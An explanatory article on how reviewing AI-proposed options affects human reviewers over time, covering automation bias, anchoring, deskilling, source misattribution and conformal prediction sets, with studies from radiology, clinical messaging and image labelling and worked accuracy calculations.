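# How reviewing AI-proposed options affects human judgement and skill over time

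## What it means to review an AI's proposal

Reviewing an AI's proposal means deciding whether to accept, change or reject something that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has produced. The proposal can be an answer, a draft, an action or a set of options, and the person who decides is the reviewer. For example, a radiologist looks at a scan on which software has marked a possible tumour, a doctor reads a reply to a patient that a language model drafted, or a programmer decides whether a coding agent may delete a folder.

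Researchers and policymakers have often recommended human reviewers as a safeguard in lending, hiring and healthcare. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that this assumes the human will override the system's wrong recommendations and accept the right ones. They add that people in experiments often cannot tell the right recommendations from the wrong ones.

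Reviewing an AI's proposals is a repeated process. The AI proposes an option, and the reviewer examines it for anywhere from half a second to half an hour, then accepts, edits or rejects it. The reviewer may or may not later learn the outcome, such as a biopsy result or a crash report. With each case, the reviewer sees one more proposal and may lose a chance to work a problem out alone.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, formally model this repetition by letting a decision depend on all the assistance the person has had before it. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they examined dealt with behaviour that changes over repeated exposure, so most of the trials provide little evidence of how a person's later reviews differ from their first.

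### Five forms of proposal

The simplest proposal is a single recommendation. For example, a bank's system returns "grant" or "refuse" for a loan application, and the loan officer follows or overrides it. Most experimental work concerns yes-or-no decisions of this kind.

A ranked list offers several candidates, best first. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a very short list, in which participants saw the model's top two answers to a question. With a list, the reviewer has to compare candidates as well as check them, and the right answer may not be on the list.

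With a restricted set, the reviewer must choose from the options the system leaves available. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) describes a system that removes actions from the person's menu at each step of a task. A single setting controls how many actions remain, from all of them to only the AI's top-ranked one. Some restricted sets are prediction sets, which are short lists of possible answers built to contain the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 95% of the time. If the right answer is missing from a ranked list, an alert reviewer can still find it and choose it, but a strictly restricted set doesn't allow this.

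A reviewer who can edit an AI's draft can accept part of it and reject the rest. In one example in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, the AI wrote a 103-word reply to a patient about knee and elbow pain, and the physician sent a 59-word version. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts. In the live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts, and nearly every draft needed editing before it was sent. Researchers in this area often measure edit distance, the amount of text that changed between the draft and the final message, because counting acceptances would miss most of what the reviewer did.

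In the last kind of review, a person approves or rejects an action before it happens. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, used to ask users by default before it ran a command or modified a file. A bad command takes effect as soon as it is approved, whereas a bad draft can sit unused until somebody notices the problem.

### Deciding well today and deciding well later

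People often confuse two questions about reviewing an AI's proposals. One is whether the reviewer decides better with the proposal than without it. The other is whether, after months of reviewing, the same person can still decide well with the AI switched off. Performance with the AI off, or unassisted performance, can fall while assisted decisions improve. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between effects *with* a technology and effects *of* it, and argue for testing people's own understanding without the AI.

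Wang and Baiocchi turn the two questions into four comparisons. In an example with invented numbers, there are four groups of similar doctors, and each doctor is on their 301st case.

- The doctors who have always worked alone get 80% right.
- The doctors who receive the AI's recommendation for the first time on this case get 88%.
- The doctors who have had it on every case get 84%.
- The doctors who had it for 300 cases and have just lost it get 76%.

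The immediate effect of assistance is 88 − 80, or +8 points. The habituation effect is 84 − 88, or −4. Their sum is the global effect, +4, which most trials implicitly set out to estimate. A trial that compared only the always-assisted doctors with the never-assisted ones would show that gain, but not that half of the initial benefit had gone. The skilling effect is 76 − 80, or −4, meaning the always-assisted doctors now do worse alone than colleagues who never had the tool. Wang and Baiocchi define these effects for a single recommendation from an algorithm that stays fixed during the trial, but they expect the same concepts to apply to the many systems built on language models that fall outside that scope.

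Habituation is a change in how a person responds to proposals that comes from seeing many of them. It can be useful, as when a reviewer learns which kinds of cases the AI gets wrong. It can also lead to routine approval, where the reviewer accepts proposals without any examination that could have led to rejection. This may be happening to programmers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, though most of those prompts are probably for safe commands. The company gives this figure as one reason several subscription plans now start in auto mode, which lets users skip such prompts.

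Deskilling is a fall in unassisted performance caused by working with the AI. Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* dates the worry about it to the factory machinery of the late nineteenth century. The most discussed field evidence is a drop in unassisted detection rates among colonoscopy specialists, which Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, still treat as contested. Deskilling is a failure of skill retention, because it affects an ability the person already had. The risk for a trainee who reviews proposals from the first day is a failure of skill formation, because they may never gain the ability.

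*Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) distinguishes performance, the temporary fluctuations in behaviour or knowledge seen during practice or just after it, from learning, the relatively permanent change that supports later recall and use in new settings. The two can move in opposite directions. In one experiment the paper reviews, people learned to calculate the volumes of four kinds of solid. Half did all the problems for one shape before going on to the next, and half did the same problems in mixed order. The first group solved more problems during practice, but the mixed group did better a week later. Similarly, among British postal workers learning to type postcodes, those who concentrated their practice reached a given level in fewer days, but those who spread it out retained the skill better.

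Nobody in those experiments used an AI, but the results show why good work during practice is weak evidence of skill. People also judge their own skill poorly, because they tend to treat their current performance as a sign of what they have learned. For someone reviewing an AI's proposals, performance is even weaker evidence of skill, because the AI did part of the work. In Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, the information scientist Kevin Crowston describes people who perform well because they are "basically borrowing skills from the AI".

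*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment closer to reviewing an AI's proposal. Participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help available on request, then alone again. In the last phase, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. That gap is hard to interpret because participants chose whether to ask, and weaker solvers may have asked more often. More relevant here is that participants performed systematically better while using the AI than they did afterwards without it. Even so, they were requesting help, which is different from judging a proposal they had not asked for.

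### What overall accuracy can show

The first question, whether decisions are better today, seems easy to settle by counting correct decisions. Schoeffer and colleagues show why the count is not enough. A final decision is right in two situations: the AI was right and the reviewer went along with it, or the AI was wrong and the reviewer put it right. Let *a* be the share of proposals that are right, *f* the share of right proposals that the reviewer wrongly overturns, and *c* the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer catches and corrects. Final accuracy is then

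A = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

In a yes-or-no decision, rejecting a wrong answer also corrects it, but with five options a reviewer can reject a wrong diagnosis and replace it with another wrong one. Only corrected errors count towards *c*.

Now take an AI that is right 95% of the time and two invented reviewers. The active one catches half of the errors, at the price of overturning 2% of the good proposals. The nearly passive one catches a tenth of the errors and never overturns anything good. Over 1,000 proposals, 50 of them wrong, the results look like this:

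| | Active reviewer | Nearly passive reviewer | Accepts everything unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals corrected (of 50) | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| Right proposals overturned (of 950) | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong final decisions | 44 | 45 | 50 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.956 | 0.955 | 0.950 |

Overall accuracy cannot show whether a reviewer is judging the AI's proposals. A reviewer who works hard and one who barely looks can differ by only one error in a thousand decisions. To detect that difference at conventional statistical thresholds, an auditor would need about 670,000 decisions from each.

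The more accurate the AI, the fewer false alarms even a conscientious reviewer can raise before review does worse than accepting every proposal. Review improves on blind acceptance only if (1 − *a*)*c* is larger than *af*. At 95% accuracy, *c* must be more than 19 times *f*. If the active reviewer overturned 3% of the good proposals instead of 2%, accuracy would drop to 0.9465, and the organisation would get more decisions right by accepting everything. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, *c* only has to be a little over twice *f*.

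The difference between the two reviewers comes out when the AI gets worse. Suppose an unfamiliar type of case brings its accuracy down to 80%, while both people go on reviewing exactly as before. The active reviewer's decisions are now 88.4% correct and the passive reviewer's 82%. An organisation that had looked only at the earlier totals would have had no warning. (The formula also gives every error the same weight, which is seldom right. A missed cancer costs more than an unnecessary scan.)

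Seeing the difference in advance requires separate estimates of *c* and *f*, so somebody has to know which proposals were wrong. One method is to place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the proposals and see whether the reviewer catches them. Catching these errors is not enough, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch them all. Peh and colleagues therefore model checking tasks with signal detection theory, a statistical method for describing how well people tell a signal from noise.

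The two rates correspond to what researchers often call over-reliance, which is accepting wrong proposals, whatever the cause, and under-reliance, which is rejecting right ones. Raees and Papangelis (2026) use the terms this way in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, and point out that a person who agrees with everything a highly accurate system recommends will perform well while merely complying. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance more narrowly, counting only people who first gave the right answer, then switched after seeing wrong advice. That definition isolates the influence of the advice, but it requires a recorded first answer, which reviewers at work rarely give. It also provides no way to infer reliance when the person's first answer matches the advice.

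### Earlier research on automation

Engineers met most of these difficulties decades ago in chemical plants and cockpits. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that automating a process leaves the operator with two jobs, monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails, and argued that automation undermines both.

Operators need skill to take over from an automatic controller, but physical skills deteriorate without practice. People retrieve knowledge efficiently when they use it often, and they build up knowledge of a process only by acting on it and seeing what happens. An operator who has watched a controller for years may therefore be inexperienced again when something unusual goes wrong and the job calls for more skill than normal. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would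 not have.

She also sees problems with monitoring. Laboratory studies of vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Her deeper objection is that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task." If a company installs a computer because it makes decisions better than the operator, the operator has no sound basis for judging which of those decisions to accept.

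The operators Bainbridge described mostly watched a controller that acted by itself, so they were not reviewers in the full sense. But in a short passage on computers that give advice, she argued that an operator who follows the advice reacts more slowly than one who works out the actions alone, and gets "no practice in being 'intelligent'". She reasoned from what psychologists then knew, without an experiment on advice. Later work in aviation supports part of her larger argument. Margondai and colleagues summarise it as showing that automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened cognitive ones, such as diagnosing a failure and deciding what to do next. Bainbridge also warned that artificially raising the computer's failure rate, as seeded errors do, would make operators stop trusting it.

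Psychologists meanwhile studied the lapses under two names. Complacency is poor monitoring of a machine that usually works, and automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion when one's own evidence should have led elsewhere. Researchers had mostly treated these as separate subjects. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on both and proposed a single explanation based on attention. Complacency appeared when manual tasks competed with the automated one for people's attention, which is roughly the position of a doctor clearing an inbox between patients. Experiments that give volunteers one proposal to review and nothing else to do may therefore understate the problem.

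Automation bias is one of several causes of over-reliance. A trainee pharmacist who approves a wrong dose because nobody taught her the right one has over-relied on the system, but she had no contrary evidence to ignore. A senior colleague who has read about a patient's allergy and still approves the drug because the software recommended it shows automation bias. More teaching might help the trainee, but it would do little for the colleague, who already knew enough to refuse.

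## How seeing a proposal first changes the judgement

The senior colleague who approved the drug already knew about the allergy. In much reviewing work, though, the reviewer sees the proposal on the screen before they know anything about the case. The proposal can then influence which evidence they look for, how long they look, and how much weight they give it.

In an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), one message to a doctor described a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. The AI's draft reply didn't mention the condition and gave general advice about stomach viruses. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that only five of the 20 physicians who reviewed the draft flagged the omission. A doctor who sees the draft first can ask whether the reply looks reasonable, which is easier than asking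 what might be wrong with the child, as they would have to without a draft.

### From the proposal to the decision

Anchoring is the tendency of a judgement to stay close to the first value or answer a person sees. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes an experiment in which nine readers rated 20 brain scans for signs of an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery wall. They read each scan once with the AI's marks and once without, and some of the marks were false. On the falsely marked scans, the inexperienced readers chose "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the marks and 7 of 30 with them. The researchers interpreted this as automation bias, but anchoring would also move ratings towards a suggested value.

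Some researchers try to count automation bias and anchoring separately. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, some with deliberately discordant AI output. When the output came without an explanation, automation bias occurred in 36.1% of the discordant cases and anchoring in 33.9%.

With an answer in view, a reviewer may look mainly for evidence that fits it. The evidence for this is indirect. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* cites a study in which physicians were more likely to accept correct suggested diagnoses than to reject incorrect ones, and interprets this as a sign that suggestions push people towards confirming information. But acceptance rates alone can't show what the physicians looked for. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and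 Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had revised their first reading of a mammogram after seeing the AI's. When they changed the classification, they sometimes said that the AI had pointed out a finding they had overlooked, and about as often that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI, so some had apparently become surer of their answer without looking at the image again.

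The reviewer may also stop searching too soon. Taib, Partridge and colleagues, in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British breast screening programme as they read mammograms with and without AI prompts. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that the 60 test cases included 14 with false negatives from the AI and 14 with false positives. A scan that the AI leaves unmarked is also a proposal, because it implies that there is nothing to find. On the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that on these cases the readers fixated less often and looked for less time. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical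 review of AI in medical diagnosis, notes that their gaze changed only when the prompts were wrong, so they were not simply hurrying through every case.

Lastly, the reviewer has to recognise an answer instead of producing one. A stomach virus is a plausible explanation for a sick child, so the draft passes a quick check. To reject it, the doctor has to think of ketoacidosis, and nothing in the draft brings that to mind. Sánchez suggests this is why some proposals are much harder to check than others. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot on a scan in a moment, but checking a fluent diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. He presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly. If it is right, it supports having reviewers commit to an answer before they see the proposal.

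### Experiments with deliberately wrong proposals

In Sánchez's view, the clearest estimate of automation bias comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In the experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast-imaging findings. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the categories, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists grounds to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

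| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Implied accuracy over the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column applies the two measured rates to 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones. Someone who accepted all 40 without looking would have scored 70%. By this estimate, only the very experienced radiologists did better, by about one point.

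These readers weren't approving everything. The inexperienced group overturned about 20% of the right suggestions and corrected about 20% of the wrong ones, so they disagreed with the system fairly often, but mostly in the wrong places. (The second figure leaves out any wrong suggestions that they replaced with another wrong category.)

The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to a clinic. Sánchez points out that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The fall from 80% to 20% also compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't measure how much worse the radiologists did with wrong suggestions than they would have done alone.

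Faulty advice from a language model similarly misled even doctors who had been trained in AI. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations. The researchers gave the other half recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

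Graders who didn't know which group a physician belonged to scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and those with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about twice as large. Physicians could choose whether to use the recommendations, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that roughly 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

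Biro and colleagues' study came closer to everyday reviewing because its physicians edited drafts and then "sent" them. Each of the 20 physicians handled 18 replies to patients, four of which contained serious errors. Besides the reply about the child, one had a typo in a medication's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* gives the average miss rate as two thirds. One physician corrected all four errors.

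At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, but only 35% to 45% sent each faulty draft unedited. So at least a fifth of the physicians edited each faulty draft but left the error in. An employer who took edits as proof of careful reading would have counted those replies as properly reviewed. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. The researchers suspected that a run of sound drafts had made the physicians less vigilant. All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis if they had written the reply themselves.

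### Whether experience protects people

Experienced reviewers generally handled wrong proposals better, but they still made errors. In the mammography experiment, the very experienced radiologists corrected more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the inexperienced ones, and were much less inclined to follow a suggestion that put the patient in too high a category. They still accepted or mishandled more than half of the wrong suggestions. Dratsch said this had surprised him in a 2023 release from the Radiological Society of North America, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. The very experienced group had only five members, who averaged more than 15 years in the job.

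Experience protected readers more in the aneurysm study. The very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 falsely marked scans as unremarkable both with and without the AI, while the moderately experienced readers rated 18 as unremarkable without it and 14 with it. Among the six breast radiologists mentioned earlier, the least experienced were the most susceptible.

The British screening readers are harder to fit into this pattern. Despite a median of 14 years' experience, they missed many cancers that the AI had left unmarked. One possible explanation is that experts can examine a false mark and dismiss it, but a missing mark gives them no reason to look. The studies differ in too many other ways to settle this.

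All the physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had taken a 20-hour course on AI, but it did not fully protect them from bad advice. Because the trial had no untrained group, it can't show whether the course helped.

### When following a proposal is justified

A person who follows good advice will sometimes be wrong because of it, but that doesn't make following it a mistake. Suppose a reviewer working alone is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and the reviewer cannot tell which of the AI's answers are wrong. The reviewer's best policy is then to accept every proposal, even though one in ten will be wrong.

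Results from Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* give this objection some support. Their participants solved reasoning problems on which the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. Some could consult a chatbot that the researchers had programmed to give either the correct answer or a confident wrong one. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports that when people consulted the chatbot and it was correct, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people working alone. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 15 points lower. On those figures, consulting the chatbot raises accuracy on average as long as it is right more than 37.5% of the time, because 25 × 0.375 equals 15 × 0.625. These participants chose to consult it, so the figures may not hold for people who receive a proposal without asking for one.

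People can also match their reliance to the quality of the advice. *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (Solans, Beretta and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which more than 400 people played an online game about drilling for oil, most of them with a system that suggested where to drill. The researchers varied the system's accuracy and measured how close to the suggestion each player clicked. Players followed accurate systems more closely than inaccurate ones, and the researchers found neither over-reliance nor under-reliance. However, players saw the oil yield after every click, whereas a doctor who approves a proposed reply to a patient may never learn what happened next.

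Many studies record only whether the reviewer agreed with a wrong proposal, which is not enough to separate justified from unjustified acceptance. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, for example, recorded automation bias whenever a resident's answer matched the AI's incorrect suggestion. This measure also counts residents who would have made the same mistake alone.

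Unaided readings of the same cases remove much of this problem. The British screening readers found 71% of the unmarked cancers without AI, so a lack of skill doesn't explain why they found only 39% with it. A system's usual reliability is only a weak justification here for looking less carefully where it has found nothing, because a missed cancer can do serious harm and the system was wrong on a large share of the test cases, although the readers may not have realised how large.

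Where there are no unaided readings, the type of error can suggest its cause. Doctors who missed the typo in the medication name had the evidence in front of them, which suggests automation bias. A doctor who didn't know that the vaccination guidance had changed was more like the trainee pharmacist who had never learned the right dose. Even the term "automation bias" may overstate the machine's role. In an experiment Sánchez describes, the same incorrect advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

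The benefits of good proposals are better established than the harm from bad ones, at least in screening. Sánchez reports on a Swedish trial, MASAI, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. With AI support, readers detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and the reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that came to light between screening rounds were no more common. Some readers may well have skipped past cancers that the AI had missed, but the programme as a whole still found more. In an eye-tracking study described by RSNA (2025), AI support also made radiologists more accurate and helped them spend more of their attention on suspicious areas.

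In open-ended diagnosis the results conflict. Sánchez cites a randomised trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 92%. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that physicians who could consult a model scored 27.5 percentage points higher than those who used conventional resources. The model alone still scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could consult it. In both trials, physicians seem to have lost more by not using good advice than by accepting bad advice.

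One trial in real consultations found no sign that doctors were copying the AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment with the notes of doctors who had not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the doctors' diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is reassuring about wholesale copying, but a test for a general shift in the notes would miss a few doctors who each accepted one bad suggestion. The experiments with planted errors can detect such cases.

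### Remembering whose idea it was

A proposal can also affect what reviewers later believe about their own contribution. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) asked 184 people to think of five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then write a sentence about each idea. Participants did half of each task alone and half with a chatbot. When using the chatbot, they could paste its text and delete from it but could not type their own, so their role was close to that of a reviewer who selects and trims proposals. They did not know a memory test would follow.

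About a week later, the researchers showed participants their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence they recognised, participants said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI support, and then answered the same question about the wording.

| Idea | Sentence | Correct about the idea's source | Correct about the sentence's source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 92.4% | 91.5% |
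| With AI | Alone | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Alone | With AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When participants had taken an idea from the chatbot but written the sentence themselves, they correctly identified the idea's source only 37.7% of the time and otherwise said the idea was their own. Their confidence in these answers averaged 80 out of 100 and was about the same whether they were right or wrong.

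Psychologists explain such errors through source monitoring, the process by which people work out where a memory came from. One clue is remembering the effort of working something out. People also tend to recognise what they produced better than what they only read. Someone who expands an AI's idea remembers that effort too, and can later mistake it for a memory of having had the idea. People guess when they cannot remember the source. Zindulka and colleagues estimated that participants truly remembered the source of about 39% of the ideas they recognised. Otherwise they guessed "with AI" 43% of the time, a slight lean towards crediting themselves.

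The test may have enlarged the effect. Participants saw the sentence but not the original idea, and 58% of them said that writing style could help them decide. Someone who recognised their own style may have assumed that the idea was theirs too. The same could easily happen at work, where people usually return to the finished document rather than the list of suggestions behind it.

Misremembering whether an idea came from an AI matters for skill because people judge their ability partly from what they remember doing. A consultant who has spent a year turning an AI's suggestions into reports may remember the ideas as their own and feel little need to practise without it. This effect is an inference, because Zindulka and colleagues measured memory for sources and not people's opinion of their own ability. They did find that participants overrated their own memory, by 12% for ideas and 6% for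 sentences. Misremembering can also lower people's opinion of themselves. Participants often credited the AI with their own idea when it had written the sentence, and Zindulka and colleagues point out that people who take an AI's mistake for their own may underestimate their expertise.

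## How a limited set of options affects the choice

The physicians who missed diabetic ketoacidosis had only one draft to review. A list of five possible illnesses might have helped if it included ketoacidosis, because they would only have had to see that it fitted the child's symptoms better than a stomach virus did. If the list left it out, any illness they chose from it would have been wrong, however carefully they compared the five.

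When an AI system chooses which options reviewers see, they compare those options instead of searching for their own. They may anchor on a suggestion if it is the only one they are shown. With several, they can weigh them against each other, but they can't tell from the list when the right option is missing.

People do stay with incomplete lists, as Cresswell, Sui and colleagues found in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024). In one part of their trial, 50 people saw photographs of everyday objects for 0.22 seconds each, followed by the AI's three likeliest labels. All 20 possible labels were on the screen, and people could choose any of them. The AI's three left out the right label about 5% of the time, but people chose a different label only 3% of the time. Even if they were right to do so every time, they accepted the list in about two-fifths of the cases where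 the right label wasn't on it. (Some of them may not have recognised the object anyway.)

### Building a prediction set

A prediction set contains one answer when the AI is confident and more when it is not, unlike a fixed list of the top three or ten answers. The usual method for making one, conformal prediction, starts with a classifier, a program that gives every possible answer a probability. It then uses past cases whose right answers are known to decide how many answers to include.

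1. For each of *m* past cases, score the right answer as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave it. A high score means the classifier thought the right answer unlikely.
2. Choose the coverage, 1 − α, which is how often the list should contain the right answer. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold *q* is the score in position *k*, where the brackets mean rounding up:

 k = ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉

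3. For a new case *x*, score every possible answer *y* in the same way and list those at or below the threshold:

 C(x) = { y : 1 − p(y | x) ≤ q }

Suppose the right labels for nine past photographs scored 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.19, 0.26, 0.34, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.85. For 90% coverage, *k* is 10 × 0.9 = 9, so the threshold is the ninth score, 0.85, and the list includes every label with a probability of at least 0.15. For 80% coverage, *k* is 8 and the threshold is 0.60, so the list includes only labels with a probability of at least 0.40.

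| New photograph | List at 90% coverage | List at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred animal (dog 0.48, cat 0.27, bear 0.17) | dog, cat, bear | dog |
| Clear vehicle (truck 0.93) | truck | truck |

If the blurred animal is a cat, a person with the longer list can still get it right, but with the shorter list they would have to reject the only option.

According to De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024) in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, this method guarantees that, on average, the list contains the right answer with a probability between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(m + 1), where 1 − α is the target coverage and m is the number of past cases. For a target of 90%, nine past cases guarantee a probability between 90% and 100%, while 120 narrow the range to 90% to 90.8%.

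The guarantee is an average over all cases, so coverage can be much lower for a rare disease than for common ones. It also holds only if new cases resemble the past ones. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) describes lists that contained the right label for 96% of ordinary photographs. On photographs altered with blur, frost or snow, coverage tended to be around 80%.

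### Short lists and long lists

A shorter list makes choosing easier but omits the right answer more often. To separate the two effects, Cresswell and colleagues compared lists of different lengths that included the right answer equally often. Their main trial had 450 participants, who labelled objects, emotions in Reddit comments, or types of names in Wikipedia sentences. Some had no help, some always saw three options, and some saw prediction sets, which averaged 1.7 to 2.5 options depending on the task. On all three tasks, people were more accurate with prediction sets than with three options.

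Prediction sets helped most when they contained only one label. A set with one label is a recommendation, so part of the benefit came from giving people less to decide. On the emotion task, prediction sets improved people's choices, but people who used them were right 59.1% of the time, while the AI's top answer was right 67.2% of the time. These participants would have done better by always accepting the top answer. On the object task, people did better than the AI.

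Lists can also become too long to be much use. The image-labelling study with the altered photographs asked 600 people to choose from 1,000 possible labels. Participants saw no suggestion, one suggestion, a top-ten list or a prediction set, and could search for any other label. For the hardest group of altered photographs, the prediction sets averaged 91 labels. They contained the right label for nine photographs out of ten, while the top-ten lists contained it for two out of ten. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* reports that prediction sets were no better than the other suggestions on easy images but had some advantage on unfamiliar ones.

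Even when a list is a sensible length, it is unclear how a person should use it. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best use of a prediction set is "underdefined". A doctor who knows the probability of each illness can weigh it against the danger of missing that illness. If she knows only that the right answer is probably one of three illnesses, she has to judge for herself how likely each one is.

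The list of options that leads to the most correct decisions may leave out the AI's most likely answer. De Toni and colleagues show this with a small calculation, adapted here to three diagnoses. Diagnosis A has a probability of 40%, B 35% and C 25%. The doctor never confuses B with C, but when either is the true diagnosis, she wrongly picks A 40% of the time. When A is true, she picks one of the three at random. Choosing from all three, she is right 49% of the time. If the list contains only B and C, she is right whenever either is true, which is 60% of the time.

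A conformal list can't produce this result, because it always adds answers in order of probability. With the better list, she will also always miss cases of A, which might be acceptable when labelling photographs but not if A is a cancer.

### Strict and lenient lists

A strict list allows only the listed answers, while a lenient one also allows others. A lenient list seems safer because an alert person can correct an omission. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested both with 2,751 online participants, who gave 194,407 answers about 1,200 photographs. The photographs, taken from an existing dataset, were distorted with visual noise, and each belonged to one of 16 categories, such as cat, truck or oven. People choosing from all 16 labels were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier alone was right 84.8%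 of the time.

In the strict version, participants had to choose from the prediction set. The lenient version added an "Other" option that let them pick any remaining label. Participants were more accurate with the strict version at every competitive level of coverage.

To explain the result, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez counted how often people in the lenient version found the right label when it was missing from the list, and how often they answered wrongly when it was on the list. The second outcome was consistently more common. But that count includes people who picked a wrong label from the list, which they could also have done in the strict version, so it doesn't isolate the harm done by the "Other" option. Overall accuracy, which was lower with the option than without it, is better evidence of that harm.

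A simple calculation makes the result less surprising. Suppose a list contains the right answer in 950 of 1,000 cases. An "Other" option can help in only 50 cases, but it can lead people away from the right answer in 950. If people find the missing answer in 20 of those 50 cases but wrongly reject the list in 30 of the 950, the option leads to ten fewer correct answers, assuming they would have chosen correctly from the list in those 30 cases. A low rate of wrongly rejecting good lists is enough to cancel the benefit, as it is when people overturn an accurate AI's proposals.

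The best coverage for a strict list depends on how well people choose from it, so the designer has to test different lengths on real people. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez reduced the number of tests by assuming that a person who finds the right label in a long list would also have found it in a shorter list that still contained it. Each answer then provides information about many lengths. Nobody can check the assumption for an individual choice, because the same person can't make the same choice afresh with another list. On average, though, participants chose the right label more often from shorter lists that contained it, except on easy images.

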